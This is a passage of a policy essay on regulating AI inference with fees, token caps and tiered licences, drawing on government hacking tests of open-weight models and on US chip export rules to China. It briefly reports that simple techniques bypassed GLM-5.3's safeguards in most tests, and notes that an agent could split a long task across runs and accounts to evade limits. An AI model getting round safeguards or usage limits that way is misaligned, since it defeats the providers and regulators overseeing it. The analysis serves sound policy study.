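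The institute tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need an expert with more than ten years' experience. It gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. These comparisons also held with a larger set of tasks and 50 million tokens.

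The gap was wider on The Last Ones, the simulated company network. With up to 100 million tokens per run, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. The institute puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

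The open-weight models were also cheaper. The table gives the institute's estimates for a run of 100 million tokens, and shows what each run would cost with a fee per token or a percentage tax.

| Model | Cost of the run | With a fee of 50 cents per million tokens | With a 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | $135 | $93.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $96 | $50.60 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $51.19 | $1.31 |

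The fee makes DeepSeek V4-Pro 43 times as expensive, although it was the weakest of these models on the network. The percentage tax adds only 12 cents to its run, but it also tracks capability poorly. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. In a similar comparison, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

The institute did little to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The costs are less certain than the performance results because they are based on the developers' advertised prices, while the institute ran the open-weight models through other hosts. The comparison also covers only hacking, and the institute warns that the results don't show whether open-weight models will match the big jump that closed models made in April 2026.

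Later tests suggest that they are beginning to. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the institute and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. In a separate test of exploiting flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious kind of result, which the best models achieved on about half of the 41 tasks.

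Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern in the security firm's own tests. At the end of 2025, every model with published results scored zero on the firm's set of long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete software exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers also rate the model highly. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3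 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the firm Irregular, which were Irregular's best results for an open model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could produce a working attack on recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of compute.

The closed models have also improved, so it isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. The lag on Epoch AI's index of general capability has averaged four months since January 2026. None of these comparisons includes GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the much harder Zero Energy network, which the AI Security Institute reported in December.

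### How tight can a limit on hosted models be?

The lag between open-weight and hosted models gives a rough idea of how far a government could restrict hosted models before attackers had a reason to switch. The AI Security Institute's figures imply that cutting the budget from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens sets an attacker back by about 13 months of progress in the models. At that rate, a lag of six and a half months corresponds to a cut of about 77%, and a four-month lag to a cut of 60%. If the limit were any tighter, an attacker would do better using an open-weight model without a limit.

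These estimates assume open-weight models gain as much from extra tokens as closed ones. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 suggests they may gain less, in which case the limit could be somewhat tighter. A fee faces the same difficulty. GLM-5.2 was already cheaper than the closed model it matched, so attackers who stay with closed models presumably do so for their greater capability or convenience. A fee on closed models alone would give them another reason to switch away.

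Attackers could be harder to stop if they switch from hosted models to private copies. A provider can monitor its own service, block dangerous requests and ban accounts, but AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases a model's weights. Suppose providers stop 40 of every 100 attackers on hosted models. If a new fee or limit drives half of the 100 to private copies, providers would stop only 20. The policy would then reduce harm only if enough attacks failed because the private models were weaker.

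### Where the inference goes

Users who move to an open-weight model may still be within the regulator's reach, because many cloud companies sell access to these models and a government can charge or license those companies like any other provider. Cuban's exemption for open-source models would give up this option. Foreign services and private hardware are harder to regulate.

Inference is easier to move than training, as Ord explains. A large training run works best with its chips together in one data centre, because they have to keep combining their results. Separate requests to a finished model don't depend on each other, so a company can answer them on chips in different buildings or countries. This lets more suppliers provide inference and makes customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls on chips less effective.

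The amount of hardware still matters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the news site TechInformed. At half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about 18 H100s, just over the 16 chips that MIRI's proposed treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer would be enough. Smaller models are also catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that those small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models within a year or less.

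The small, intensive uses that worry regulators most are also the easiest to move outside the rules. Someone with a single target might need only a few machines for a few days, while a translation company with millions of customers would need a whole data centre.

Leakage that the regulator doesn't expect affects a fee and a cap differently. In the example with a $4 fee or a cap of 6 trillion tokens a day, suppose a fifth of the demand can move to private hardware at an extra cost of $1 per million tokens. Under the fee, the remaining users buy 4.8 trillion tokens and those who move generate 1.8 trillion privately, for a total of 6.6 trillion. Under the cap, the permit price falls to $2.50 as users leave, hosted use stays at 6 trillion, and the total rises to 7.8 trillion.

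A regulator who expects the leakage can correct for it with either a fee of $4.75 or a cap of 4.2 trillion on hosted use. If demand then turns out to be $3 higher than forecast, total use rises to 9 trillion under the fee and 6.6 trillion under the cap, compared with a best level of about 8 trillion. Without leakage, the cap would have held use at 6 trillion. Leakage lets total use rise with demand, which brings it closer to the best level. This resembles Montero's result that weak enforcement favours caps when demand is uncertain. The conclusion here assumes that private inference is no more harmful than hosted inference, which is doubtful for cyberattacks.

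A country that taxes tokens based on the customer's location may still have to collect the tax from American or Chinese companies, which is a political problem as well as a practical one. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Acting as a group would help, since a large market is harder to threaten. The United States could use the same pressure against a cap or a licensing rule that kept American models out.

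### Inference that nobody sells

A tax on sales and a cap on tokens sold both miss the inference a laboratory runs for itself. Ord points out that the EU's obligations for advanced models begin only when a company puts the model on the European market. A laboratory could make its best model much more capable before then without anyone outside knowing.

Extending a percentage tax to internal use would require assigning a price to output that is never sold. Suppose a laboratory generates 10 trillion tokens a month with an unreleased model. A 10% tax comes to $1 million if the tokens are worth $1 per million and $10 million if they are worth $10 per million. The laboratory would argue for the lower figure, and there would be no sale price to check it against. A fee per operation or chip-hour avoids this dispute because it doesn't depend on the value of the output.

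To enforce either a fee or a cap, someone would have to record the operations or chip-hours used. If the laboratory rents its chips, the cloud company can record them, but it can't easily tell whether the laboratory is using the model to serve customers, test safety or improve its successor. If the laboratory owns its chips, the regulator needs inspectors or a reliable meter on the hardware. A limit on the total number of chips is easier to check and applies to every use, including training and safety work.

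Other companies can also run open-weight models internally. TechInformed reports that some conditions in Kimi K3's licence, including a separate agreement for large hosting businesses, don't apply to internal use, so the developer may not know who these companies are. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips, along with hardware that can confirm how its owner uses it. Both remain research proposals. Ord would also require laboratories to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them. A regulator couldn't measure inference from these disclosures, but could use them to decide where measuring it matters.

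### When each country chooses for itself

Countries may also choose different instruments. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Mideksa and Weitzman, 2019) studies several countries whose pollution harms one another. Each country does best for itself by applying Weitzman's original slope rule to its own value and harm, whatever the others do. This result assumes that countries act separately and that surprises in one country are unrelated to surprises in another.

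The best choice for each country can be bad for all of them. *Pricing Pollution* (Mideksa 2020) shows that a fee in one country imposes risk on the others, because it lets that country's use vary and every country bears the resulting harm. Suppose ten identical countries each have a value slope of 1 and a σ² of 4, and each extra trillion tokens used anywhere raises marginal harm in every country by 25 cents. A country that chooses a fee instead of a cap gains $1.5 million a day, but the other nine lose $0.5 million each, so the world is $3 million a day worse off.

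Surprises in the demand for inference are probably shared across countries, since companies release new models in many countries at once. Use would then rise and fall together in every country with a fee. Mideksa finds that when surprises are fully shared, fees everywhere are best only if the value slope is at least 2n² times the harm slope in one country, where n is the number of countries. The required multiple is 200 for ten countries and 80,000 for 200 countries. With ten countries, one or two would still choose a fee, although the group would do best if none did.

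A union of countries takes more of this shared harm into account than a single country does, so Mideksa predicts that unions will choose caps more often. The EU's carbon market fits that prediction. Mideksa also shows that caps set out of self-interest can do better than the best possible fees, even though countries acting alone set both too loosely.

These models leave out evasion and assume that the rules cover all the pollution in each country. That assumption is less likely to hold for inference than for power stations, because a user can send the next request to another country. The models also apply only if the harm crosses borders. A published attack method can be used against anyone, but a country mainly concerned about spam in its own language has little reason to consider its neighbours.

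### Which failures matter for the choice?

Private copies of open-weight models, foreign services, unrecorded internal use and providers that misreport their tokens make both a fee and a tradable cap harder to enforce. None of these problems is a good reason to prefer one instrument over the other, although unexpected leakage does more damage under a cap. A cap also gives companies the strongest reason to cheat when demand is high.

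Whether an instrument needs a continuous count of inference compute is a better basis for choosing one. If regulators can check only chips, buildings and approved customers, they can enforce hardware limits and licences but not an accurate fee or a permit market. Harm that crosses borders is another reason to prefer limits, provided that enough countries enforce them.

Regulators could most easily start with the most capable closed models, because only a few companies run them. If a rule covered only those models, evidence from hacking tests suggests that users could get similar capability from an open-weight model after about four to seven months.

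## Can a fee and a cap be combined?

A regulator can combine a fee with a cap. Weitzman compared a single fee with a single cap because they are simple and familiar, but he saw no good reason in principle to ignore other schemes, such as a two-tier price. Economists have worked out several combinations, and in theory most of them do better than either instrument alone.

### A cap with a price floor and a price ceiling

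Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed the best-known combination. The government issues a fixed number of tradable permits. A firm that exceeds its permits pays a set fee for each extra unit, and a firm with permits left over receives a smaller set payment for each one. Nobody would pay more for a permit than the fee or sell one for less than the payment, so the fee is a ceiling on the permit price and the payment is a floor.

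In the earlier example with steep harm, marginal private value is 14 − q dollars per million tokens when demand is high and 10 − q when it is low, and marginal harm is 2(q − 6), where q is in trillions of tokens a day. Suppose the regulator issues permits for 8 trillion tokens a day, with a price floor of $2.67 per million tokens and a ceiling of $5.33. When demand is high, the permit price under a plain cap would be $6. With the ceiling, users buy extra permits at $5.33 until use reaches 8.67 trillion, where another million tokens is worth only $5.33 to them. When demand is low, the permit price under a plain cap would be $2. With the floor, users sell permits back at $2.67 until use falls to 7.33 trillion.

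| Policy | Use when demand is high | Use when demand is low | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 fee | 10 | 6 | $2.67 million |
| Cap of 8 | 8 | 8 | $0.67 million |
| Cap of 8 with floor and ceiling | 8.67 | 7.33 | None |

The combination gives the best level of use in both cases. The government collects about $3.6 million on a day of high demand and pays out about $1.8 million on a day of low demand. It could avoid the payments by auctioning the permits with a minimum price of $2.67.

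This scheme is a fee if the floor and ceiling are equal, and a cap if the floor is zero and the ceiling is too high to matter, so the best combination can't do worse than the better of the two. With the shallow harm line, 2 + 0.25q, the best floor and ceiling are $3.60 and $4.40, which is close to a plain fee. Suppose harm on that line also rises by $1 when demand is high and falls by $1 when it is low. A plain cap is then better than a plain fee, but the best combination still has a floor and a ceiling, now further apart at $2.80 and $5.20.

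The match is exact because the regulator can adjust two prices and demand has only two levels. It would also be exact if demand were halfway between them, because the best level of use would then equal the cap of 8 trillion. At other levels of demand, use differs from the best level. If marginal value is 13 − q, the best level is 8.33 trillion, but the permit price is only $5, so nobody pays the ceiling price and use stays at 8 trillion. If marginal value is 16 − q, the best level is 9.33 trillion, but use rises to 10.67 trillion.

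If the forecasting error is equally likely to be anywhere between −$3.46 and +$3.46, which keeps σ² at 4, the average loss is $0.26 million a day. Moving the floor to $2.27 and the ceiling to $5.73 reduces it to $0.17 million, still a quarter of the loss under the cap.

### Ceilings and cliffs

A government can also set a price ceiling without a floor, often called a safety valve. In *Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change*, Pizer (2002) simulated a carbon market in which companies could buy extra permits at a fixed trigger price. The best price policy gave five times the expected benefit of the best quantity policy. Capping emissions at their 1990 level produced an expected loss of $3 trillion, but adding a trigger price of $50 per ton turned that into an expected gain of $150 billion.

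Most of this improvement comes from limiting the cost of a badly chosen cap. Inference use is growing so quickly that a cap on it could become badly wrong within months, so a price ceiling would be valuable there too. But if demand outgrows the cap and the regulator doesn't change it, users will pay the ceiling price for every token above the cap, and the policy will have become a fee.

A price ceiling is dangerous if harm has a cliff, because anyone willing to pay the ceiling price can push use past the cliff. The earlier example had a cliff that added $10 million of damage on any day when use passed 8 trillion tokens. The $5.33 ceiling would allow that damage whenever demand was high. Before counting that damage, the floor and ceiling together save $0.67 million a day compared with the cap, but the damage averages $5 million a day. The regulator should then keep the floor and drop the ceiling,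 which preserves half of the saving.

*Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2008) suggests a compromise called an allowance reserve, which limits how many extra permits the government will sell. If the cliff were at 8.5 trillion tokens, the regulator could offer permits for 0.4 trillion more at $5.33. Use would reach 8.4 trillion when demand was high, and the policy would keep $0.61 million of the $0.67 million saving. This works only if the regulator knows roughly where the cliff is, because otherwise even a small reserve may be too large.

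### Charges that rise with harm

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, argue that Weitzman's comparison is unfair to taxes. A cap beats a fee in his model only because the fee must be the same for every unit, even when later units do more harm. If a single firm causes all the harm, the government can charge it a rate equal to the marginal harm of each unit. In the steep-harm example, the first 6 trillion tokens would be free and the rate would then rise by $2 for each further trillion. The firm would choose the best quantity at every level of demand. The government would need to know only the expected harm at each quantity, whereas setting the best flat fee or cap also requires a forecast of demand.

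They describe a cap as another charge of this kind, zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it. Harm rarely follows that pattern, so they expect a cap to do much worse than a charge equal to expected harm.

Their argument is less straightforward when many firms contribute to the same harm. The right rate then depends on everyone's total use, which no firm knows until the end of the week or month. Kaplow and Shavell think firms would soon learn to estimate it, as they already estimate next week's prices for supplies. They also describe a permit scheme that avoids the problem, in which each permit carries a usage fee equal to the marginal harm of the unit it covers. In the example, permits for the first 6 trillion tokens would be free to use, and the fees on the rest would rise in steps. When demand was high, users would stop at the permit with a $5.33 fee, and a permit with no fee would sell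 for $5.33. The scheme is like a floor and ceiling with many more steps, so it works at any level of demand.

In 1978, Weitzman, in *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, had rejected charges that depend on what other firms do, because firms might find them arbitrary or too complicated. He looked for the best rule that depends only on a firm's own quantity. If value and harm change in straight lines, it is a price plus a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. For inference, the rate on a firm's next million tokens would be

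p̂ + k(x − x̂),

where x is the firm's use, x̂ is its target and p̂ is the rate at the target. If n similar firms have demand surprises with correlation ρ, and harm depends on their total use, his conditions give

k = d[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With ten firms and the steep harm line, d is 2. If the firms' surprises are independent, each firm's rate should rise by $2 for every trillion tokens above its target. If the surprises always move together, the rate should rise by $20, because an increase at one firm then means equal increases at the other nine.

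Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, point out a drawback of a rising rate, which is that firms no longer face the same price for their last unit, as they would under a flat fee. A hospital group might pay $5 per million tokens while a small clinic pays $1, even if the group would put the tokens to better use. They find that the schedule should be steeper when total demand is harder to predict, and flatter when firms differ more in ways the regulator can see. Users of inference range from students to multinationals, so a charge that rose with a company's total use would mostly penalise size, though a charge on the budget for a single task would penalise it less.

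### A tiered schedule for inference

A government could apply these ideas to inference with three tiers. Short tasks would be free or carry a small flat fee. Longer tasks would carry a rising fee, and the longest would need a licence, as would any use of a dangerous capability such as writing software exploits. The numbers in the table are only illustrative.

| Tokens for one task | Rule | What sets the upper boundary | Main way it could fail |
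|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 million | Free | The budget that covers most ordinary tasks, if attacks rarely succeed within it | Better models make short runs dangerous |
| 2.5 to 15 million | Fee rising from 50 cents to $2 per million | Half the smallest budget that completed a full test attack | Attackers pay the fee or divide the work |
| Over 15 million, or any use of a dangerous capability | Licence with a quota | The holder's approved work | Licence holders misuse it or lose control of their accounts |

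The 15-million-token boundary leaves some margin, because models needed 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, the simulated company network, when the AI Security Institute tested them. A much lower boundary would achieve little. Open-weight models lag by only four to seven months on hacking, so attackers have a reason to switch to them once a limit cuts a 50-million-token budget to somewhere between 10 and 20 million.

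A rising fee makes sense only if attackers make up a larger share of the users with large budgets. For a known attacker in the earlier example, marginal harm falls from $39,000 per million tokens at a budget of 2 million to $1,600 at 50 million, so a fee that followed the harm would fall too. Suppose attackers are one in 100,000 of those who use 2 million tokens on a task, which makes the expected marginal harm 39 cents per million. It would be higher at 50 million tokens only if attackers were more than about one in 4,000 of the users at that budget. Their share could be that high, but it could also fall with larger budgets, because coding agents are making long runs common in programming.

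The fee may be more useful for encouraging honest users to get a licence. Suppose the rate is 50 cents per million tokens between 2.5 and 5 million, $1 up to 10 million and $2 up to 15 million. A run of 15 million tokens then costs $16.25 in fees. That won't stop an extortionist who expects thousands of dollars, but a security company with 1,000 such runs a month could save about $16,000 a month by getting a licence that waived the fee. Attackers would be less willing to apply, because officials would check who they were. If 10 of 1,000 heavy accounts belong to attackers and 900 of the honest ones get licences, investigators would have only 100 accounts left to examine, and the attackers' share would rise from 1% to 10%.

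This sorting depends on licences being quick and cheap to get. If approval takes months, small companies and independent researchers will stay in the middle tier with the attackers. The schedule would also give people a reason to divide a long task into short ones or spread it across accounts, so providers would have to add up related runs. That is hard when an agent can finish one run by writing a summary and start another from it under a different name.

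### Revising the boundaries

In *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, Baumol and Oates (1971) proposed a way to set a charge without measuring harm in dollars. The government chooses a target, such as a maximum level of sulphur dioxide in a city's air, and raises the charge until the city meets it. Because every polluter faces the same charge, those who can cut pollution most cheaply make the largest cuts. In one water-quality case they cite, uniform charges would have cost about half as much as direct controls.

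Raising a flat fee until a target is met could work for spam, where a regulator might aim to halve the number of AI-written messages. It would be a poor way to prevent a rare, severe attack, because the regulator would learn that the fee was too low only after the attack. The regulator could instead set the target in tests. For example, it could require that a model complete a standard test attack in fewer than 5% of runs at the largest compute budget available without a licence, and lower that budget whenever a new model reached 5%.

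Baumol and Oates warn that frequent changes are expensive for the firms that must adapt. They would use such targets sparingly, where the harm is clearly large and cutting the activity clearly reduces it. Weitzman adds that firms won't take a rule seriously if they expect it to change soon, and that they can't easily undo investments they made because of it. Kaplow and Shavell are more confident about adjustment. They would have the government issue more permits when the permit price is above the marginal harm and fewer when it is below.

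For inference, the government could publish a fixed formula for the licence boundary and update only the numbers. For example, it could set the boundary at half the smallest budget that completed the test attack, and repeat the test at every major release. Companies could then plan for a lower boundary even if they didn't know exactly when it would come.

Under such a formula, the boundary would have to halve every three months to hold an attacker's capability constant, because a 20-fold bigger budget adds about as much capability as 13 months of progress in the models. Starting from 15 million tokens, the boundary would reach the free tier's 2.5 million after about eight months and fall below 1 million within a year. Ordinary programmers would then need licences for routine work.

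The regulator would have to stop tightening long before that. Better defences might allow it to stop safely, and a tighter limit on hosted models would help little once open-weight models could complete the same attack. If neither happened, the regulator would have to rely on the other half of the third tier, which requires a licence for dangerous capabilities whatever the budget. A limit on tokens could therefore be useful for perhaps half a year after a model's release, while providers and governments decided who should have its most dangerous capabilities.

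### American chip sales to China

The United States has already combined a fee with a volume limit on chips, though not on inference. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, President Trump announced in December 2025 that companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip to China if they paid the government a 25% fee.

The volume limit is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, used to refuse licences for these exports by default, but since 15 January 2026 it has considered applications case by case. For each chip model, an exporter must show that the total computing performance sold to China and Macau is at most half of what it has shipped to American customers since the model's launch, and that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips. An independent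 American laboratory must test each shipment, and the buyer must have procedures to keep military users from accessing the chips remotely.

The government collects the charge as an import duty. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States but exempted chips for American data centres. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so an American import duty would not normally affect sales to China. But as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains, the bureau still presumes it will refuse exports to China from other countries. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where the government collects the duty, before they go to China.

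Charging a fee on every unit under a firm limit works like a cap with a price floor and no price ceiling. In the steep-harm example, a $2.67 fee on all tokens and a cap of 8 trillion would result in 8 trillion tokens when demand was high and 7.33 trillion when it was low. The form of the chip policy therefore suits harm that jumps past a threshold, because no exporter can pay to exceed the limit.

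The duty and the limit have little to do with harm, however. The duty stays at 25% however many chips are sold, and once a chip is in a Chinese data centre, its owner can run it continuously without paying more. The limit rises with American sales and applies separately to each eligible chip model, so there is no fixed total. The rule's stated purpose is to keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. Tying the limit to American sales suits that purpose, but it doesn't prevent a dangerous amount of inference if both countries' capacity keeps growing.

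China's own import controls seem to have limited sales more than the American terms did. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

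Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the duty would have come to about $600 million. The duty probably had little effect on how many chips reached China. When a cap already keeps sales below demand, a modest charge takes some of the profit created by scarcity but doesn't change the quantity sold.

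On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The president could expand or end the duty after an update due by 1 July, according to MLex's *US imposes 25 percent tariffs on certain semiconductor chips* (2026), but neither that review nor the volume limit gave Washington control over what Beijing would allow.

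The case also shows how a licence requirement can weaken. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals. The report does not link the pressure to the duty, but a government that earns money on each approved sale has a reason to approve more. If inference licences carried a fee, the agency granting them should not depend on the revenue.

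Remote access was a larger gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent one in another country. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. It also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

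Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Licensed sales to China in the October quarter were running at less than $10 billion a year. The comparison is rough because some of the lost revenue would come from customers with no connection to China. Even so, the duty and the volume limit probably covered only a small part of the American computing power that Chinese companies could use.
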